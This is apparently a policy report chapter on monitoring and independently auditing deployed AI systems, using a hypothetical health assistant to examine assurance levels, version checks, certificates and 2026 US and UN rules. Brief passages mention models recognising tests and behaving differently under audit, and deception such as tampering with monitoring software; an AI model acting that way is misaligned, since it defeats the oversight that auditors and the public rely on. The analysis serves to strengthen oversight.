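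It is unclear when these duties begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reads the amendment as applying them from 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products. This reading has a basis, because the amendment postpones parts of the Act's Chapter III, while the duties to monitor and report are in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It is hard to see how an authority could enforce the duties before those rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

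The Act's high-risk rules will generally cover systems already on the market when the rules start to apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of an assistant released in November 2027 could therefore go years without a duty to monitor it, even if its users change completely.

### In-service reporting for driverless cars

The UN adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 sets requirements for vehicle approvals that participating countries recognize from one another. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 gives countries outside that system, such as the United States and China, a common text to put into national law. This second text requires a safety management system, several kinds of testing, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that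 tracks vehicle regulation. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the vehicles also need a system for storing driving data.

According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. Reports from the road therefore matter more than under a conventional vehicle standard, because there may be no fixed test to expose a false assumption in a manufacturer's safety case before the cars are in use.

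An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date, which fits the usual delay of about six months for UN regulations. Some practical work is unfinished. A May 2026 guidance document on GlobalAutoRegs contains reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences", but a list of further work on the same site, also from May, still included the practical implementation of in-service monitoring. The site reports that the working group has since asked for permission to draft amendments to both texts.

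Driverless cars are easier to monitor than chatbots. A company such as Waymo runs its own fleet and can read the cars' records, and a serious crash leaves damage that people notice. When a chatbot fails to recognize a user's heart attack, the record looks like an ordinary conversation, and the provider doesn't see the harm.

### False alarms, privacy and hidden use

More monitoring also means more false alarms. A provider with 20 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, can expect about ten false alarms a year. Sequential tests can limit false alarms for a single criterion, but a provider with many criteria has to divide the permitted error among them. Small groups add to the false alarms. The assistant handles about 137 emergencies a day. If they were spread evenly over the 72 groups in the earlier example, about 11 groups would be empty on a typical day, and a share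 of zero makes the population stability index infinite.

Staff who investigate one false alarm after another will start to ignore alarms. How sensitive an alarm should be depends on what it triggers. An alarm that makes a doctor read 20 conversations can be sensitive, but one that automatically revokes a certificate should require much stronger evidence.

Privacy limits what the provider can collect. ETSI's list of evidence includes what users typed and what the system replied, which for the health assistant means people's symptoms. Removing names may not be enough to keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details in an incident report can help an outsider identify the user. The provider could delete each conversation after grading it and keep only totals, but it then couldn't investigate a complaint that arrives three months later, or check old replies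 with a better grader. A sensible compromise would be to delete most conversations quickly and keep the flagged ones and a random sample for longer, under strict access rules.

The provider may not see the conversations. If an insurer runs the assistant on its own servers, the provider depends on what the insurer tells it, and the developer of the underlying model probably knows even less. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. The insurer could run the provider's grader and send back only the counts, much as the hospitals in the sepsis study shared results without moving patient records. Someone would still have to combine the counts from different organizations, because a small clinic has too few emergencies to reveal a pattern.

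### Thresholds chosen by the audited company

On all three of ETSI's paths, the provider defines the scope, the metrics and the assessment criteria. An outside auditor verifies or accepts these choices "where applicable". The provider also manages the procedure for revising its measurements in response to the results. ACME, which failed its check with a drift of 0.27, could raise the limit from 0.20 to 0.30 and pass.

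ETSI requires a justification for each threshold. It also requires customers and other stakeholders to approve the measurement plan at the start, and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements it must meet. A new threshold alone is not listed as a reason for new approval. This gap would be easy to close by requiring approval for every threshold change and reporting results against both the old and new thresholds for a year.

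Automatic certificates give providers another reason to prefer loose limits, because they could lose the certificate overnight under a strict one. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Others mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

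Choosing a system's limits takes detailed knowledge of the system, which providers can argue outsiders lack. A standard drift limit of 0.20, for example, would be far too loose for the health assistant, and finding a better one requires the failure rates for each group. The provider can calculate a limit and publish the calculation, but someone who doesn't profit when the assistant passes should decide whether to accept it.

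## Who audits AI systems and what they can see

The people who know most about the health assistant work for its provider, which earns more if the assistant passes the audit. People with no financial stake in the result may see only what any patient sees. Choosing an auditor therefore usually means giving up some access or some independence, although a good law or contract can reduce the loss.

### Four kinds of auditor

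| Auditor | What it can see | Independence | What it can check for the health assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's internal team | All the provider's records, settings and unreleased versions | The provider employs it and can overrule it | Every criterion, but outsiders have to trust the verdict |
| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | The provider usually chooses and pays it | The 2% limit and whether staff followed procedures, if it gets the records |
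| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It doesn't need the provider's business | Legal duties such as incident reports, and the 2% limit if it has technical staff |
| Outside researcher | The public service, and sometimes records from users or deployers | Usually high, but the provider can block access | Replies to test messages, but not who the real users are |

An outside researcher could send 149 invented emergency messages to a clinic's website and publish every dangerous reply. Even a few would be worth knowing about. But 149 good replies wouldn't support the 2% limit, because the researcher doesn't know what real patients write or whether the other websites run the same version.

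Outsiders sometimes have better data than the company, as the hospitals did when they tested Epic's sepsis model on their own patients. An insurer that offers the health assistant may know from claims which customers later went to hospital. An auditor with records from both the insurer and the provider could learn more than either knows alone.

A regulator can demand records from an unwilling company, but it needs staff who can understand those records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists. They acknowledge that British and American government institutes have found problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. They still prefer that private auditors do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent audits. Many of the co-authors work for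 organizations that test or certify AI, so they would gain from a larger market, but they also know from experience what companies let auditors see.

### What outside assessors saw at the end of 2025

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors at the end of 2025 had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send messages to a model and read its replies, as ordinary users can. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, including to internal documents and the model's written reasoning. Access to a model's parameters, which is part of "white-box" access, was rare.

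Most assessments were also one-off, and companies often updated a system without letting outsiders reassess it. Companies took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and some didn't name the assessor in their published reports. Assessors focused much more on what models could do than on how companies managed risk.

Some of this may have changed during 2026. But a one-off test through an ordinary account can check only a few kinds of criteria. It can show that a model gave dangerous advice, for example, but not that staff followed the release procedure.

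### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels apply to companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Their cost estimates are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and selected documents | Differences between the documents and what staff actually do |
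| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and hidden systems |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring software |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

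An assurance level describes confidence in an audit's result, not the safety of the system, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company, and neither is likely to uncover fraud. A level 1 auditor largely believes what the company states. It might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and asks staff how they actually make decisions, so it can catch a company that reports only its best results.

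Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would be practical by mid-2026. They thought level 4 was not yet feasible but could be by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

These levels would cover the developer of the general model behind the health assistant, but not a provider that only builds on that model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a provider is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

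### How a correct audit can mislead

An auditor can make no mistakes and still leave readers with a false impression. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

**Auditing only the safest version of a product understates its overall failure rate.** Suppose the health assistant's provider runs one version on clinics' websites, another in a phone app and a third in insurers' call centres. The website version handles 50% of all emergencies and misses 1% of those it handles, the app handles 30% and misses 2%, and the call-centre version handles 20% and misses 7%. An auditor who tests only the website version will correctly report a 1% miss rate, but the rate across all three is 0.5% + 0.6% + 1.4% = 2.5%. AI companies often have many more versions, including internal ones with fewer restrictions.

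**Settings that change after the audit.** A provider can keep the audited model but later change a filter, a tool or the rule that decides which model answers. Suppose the audited model misses 1.5% of emergencies, and the provider later sends some conversations to a cheaper model that misses 4%. The assistant stays within the 2% limit only if the cheaper model handles no more than a fifth of emergencies.

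Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose an assistant asks people with chest pain one more question before it tells them to call an ambulance. That may be harmless by itself. A clinic then adds a booking tool that closes the chat as soon as someone chooses an appointment. The tool works as its maker intended, but a patient who chooses a Thursday appointment never sees the advice to call an ambulance. Conversely, good controls can make a risky model safe enough to use.

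A company may protect its public service well but store the model itself carelessly. A thief who copies the model can run it without the filters that the auditor tested.

Models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it, so good behaviour during an audit does not guarantee the same behaviour in use.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions. This would help especially with the first and last problems. But auditors who examine the whole company can still overlook a booking tool that one clinic installed. For the health assistant, someone also has to test the complete service on the websites where patients use it.

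### Checking that the audited version is the one in use

The auditor first has to record the whole configuration it tested, including any rule for switching between models. It can calculate a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the servers that answer patients report the same codes, they should have the same files.

The auditor still has to trust the servers' report. Special hardware can sign the report so that a company can't easily forge it, but Brundage and colleagues expect such checks only at level 4. A more ordinary problem is that the health assistant's provider can't calculate a hash of the general model, because the supplier keeps the file on its own servers.

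Comparing behaviour avoids this problem. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and look for it in the public service. Suppose the audited version starts its reply to a certain message with "I'm sorry" 30% of the time, and the public service runs another version that does so 40% of the time. With about 280 replies from each, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference about 80% of the time. In practice, the auditor would use many messages, because another version might answer one of them in the same way.

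The messages should come from ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognize as the auditor's. The auditor needs more than one account because companies often give different versions of a system to different users. If a tenth of users get another version, an auditor with 29 randomly chosen accounts has a 95% chance of seeing it.

A signature can still miss a small change. If a new filter affects only Spanish messages about chest pain, a thousand English messages will not reveal it. The auditor should also take a random sample of real conversations from the logs, send the same messages to the audited copy and compare the replies. The logs need to cover every website and every hour of the day, because a provider that selects which conversations to hand over can control what the auditor finds.

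### Certificates that expire when conditions change

A deployed system that matches the audited one on the day of the audit may soon change. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and which changes require a new review. If a condition no longer holds, the certificate lapses or drops to a lower level until the auditor reviews the change. Unlike ETSI's "living certificate", which depends on continuous measurements, this one can lapse before anyone has measured a failure.

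The health assistant's certificate could have rules like these:

| Event | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| A clinic changes the colour of its website | None |
| The provider rewrites the instructions about urgent care | Suspended until the auditor has tested the new version |
| The statistical signature no longer matches | Suspended until the provider explains why |
| Patients writing in their first language fall below 75% of emergencies | Suspended until the auditor has assessed the new mix |
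| Twelve months pass | Expires |

Rules that suspend a certificate after every change can be too strict. If the provider changes something every week and each review takes three days, the certificate will be suspended more than 40% of the time, and clinics will soon ignore its status. Brundage and colleagues warn against overreacting to small changes, but note that nobody has agreed on how large a change in capability should trigger a new certificate. Until there is agreement, each auditor will have to decide the threshold with its client, which is another reason to care about who pays the auditor.

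Customers also need to be able to tell when a certificate has lapsed. If the provider leaves last year's audit report on its website, a clinic may never find out that the verdict has changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows the latest conclusions about each company.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which allows employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers only tools that substantially help or replace human judgement.

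The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each group and divides it by the highest group's share. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.70. The law requires this measurement but sets no minimum ratio, so the audit doesn't determine whether the tool is fair. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.30, and still comply, although a rejected candidate might use the number in a discrimination case.

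The audit partly covers differences between users, because the auditor has to report results by sex and by race or ethnicity, separately and in combination, but not by age or disability. The city's rules also allow an auditor to combine data from several employers, so a good combined ratio may hide poor results at one of them.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, but couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an employer without a report may have no such tool or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it.

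A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, examined how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had received two complaints about such tools in about two years. The low number is weak evidence that people were satisfied with the tools, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

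The two studies show that a precise formula achieves little when employers decide whether they need an audit and the city rarely checks their decisions, though neither study measured whether hiring became fairer. A law that relied on complaints would probably work even worse for the health assistant, because its failures often go unnoticed.

### The American rules of 2026

Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and six companies made a voluntary commitment to the White House.

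| Rule | Who has to hire an auditor | Criteria | Users and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The largest frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The law's duties, including compliance with the company's own safety framework | The company must publish languages, intended uses and restrictions |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | State law, with methods that auditors propose | No specific tests |
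| Virginia, HB 797 | Nobody | Still under study | Still under study |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily, by 31 December 2026 | Undefined | Not mentioned in the published deadlines |

Illinois is the first state to require annual audits by independent third parties, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations.

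The company sets the thresholds in its framework and may set lenient ones. The framework must also explain how the company decides when a modified model needs a new public report, so the company itself defines which changes matter. The audit rules don't invalidate an existing report if the model changes before the next annual audit.

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. At a 2% failure rate, the health assistant would miss 1,000 emergencies a year. An Illinois audit of the model's developer would not look for these failures, because each would be a separate incident and none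 would involve the model behavior listed in the definition.

The law mentions users only indirectly, by requiring developers to list a new model's supported languages and intended uses when they release it. An auditor can check that Spanish is on the list, but the law doesn't require anyone to find out whether the model is as safe in Spanish as in English.

The rules on access are stronger. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted report, which must describe the methods and any conflicts of interest.

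According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine could therefore cost less than a level 2 audit. Even for the smallest company covered, that fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so companies may fear bad publicity more.

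Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a California state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers whether they can assess the risks of systems "in operation". This wording allows the agency to ask how applicants would deal with changing users and settings, but does not require it to.

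The law became weaker in the legislature. An early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This seems better for injured users, but it gives companies less reason to hire an auditor. An earlier draft also defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system complied with state law, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final definition covers the internal controls and processes needed for compliance, so an auditor could approve those without testing the company's product.

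The companion law, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out these audits in California must be registered. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit or take on a client if another interest would impair their judgement. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but this waiting period does not appear in the summary of the final law.

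Virginia is further behind. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders a study of whether the state should have a framework for organizations that check AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 for the study. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

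The first compulsory audits under these state laws will come in 2028, before California's register opens. A policy analyst told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", which may be true of new bills.

The White House accord of September 2026 is faster but much looser. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, as reported by Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, without letting anyone test a model.

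### Whether companies should pay their own auditors

Illinois and California let companies pay their auditors, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the audit's result. Illinois also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on result-based payment necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may soften its findings to win next year's contract.

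The small number of clients makes this worse. In other fields, rules on independence often treat a client as a concern if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

There is a reasonable case for having AI companies pay their own auditors. The companies create the risk, so they should bear the cost instead of taxpayers. Manufacturers of electrical goods have long paid independent laboratories to test their products, and this can work well when customers avoid untested ones. Auditors also have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the collapse came too late to help people who had already relied on Andersen's audits.

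The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

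The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI system. Still, California could easily copy the arrangement by assigning an auditor from its list of designated organizations and collecting the fee from the company, although its new laws don't provide for this. The main difficulty would be finding enough qualified auditors for random assignment to be meaningful.

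### Auditing before anyone has settled the criteria

At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. According to Citizen Portal, the chamber's representative argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a register without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its point is hard to dismiss. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which supports outside assessment in principle, finds little agreement on the key risks and notes that it is difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

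The head of the Transparency Coalition told the same hearing that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts and that AI needs the same kind of public confidence. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because AI auditors have nothing for judging "acceptably safe" like the detailed rules accountants have for what counts as revenue or debt.

Under the accord, the six companies must hire auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to set minimum standards for their safety controls. An auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance warns that an assessor who helped design the controls may not be objective. She also criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but she is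 right that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Auditors can already check many factual claims, so waiting for complete standards would also be a mistake. If the health assistant's provider states that the May version missed 12 of 1,000 test emergencies, an auditor can examine the test, repeat part of it and find out whether the websites run that version, all without a national standard for medical chatbots. But the auditor should not call the assistant "safe" based on these checks alone.

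Some criteria will come from these early audits, as auditors discover which questions companies can't answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance, as many scientists do. A clinic could then see whether the provider had raised the limit from 2% to 3% after a week of poor results.
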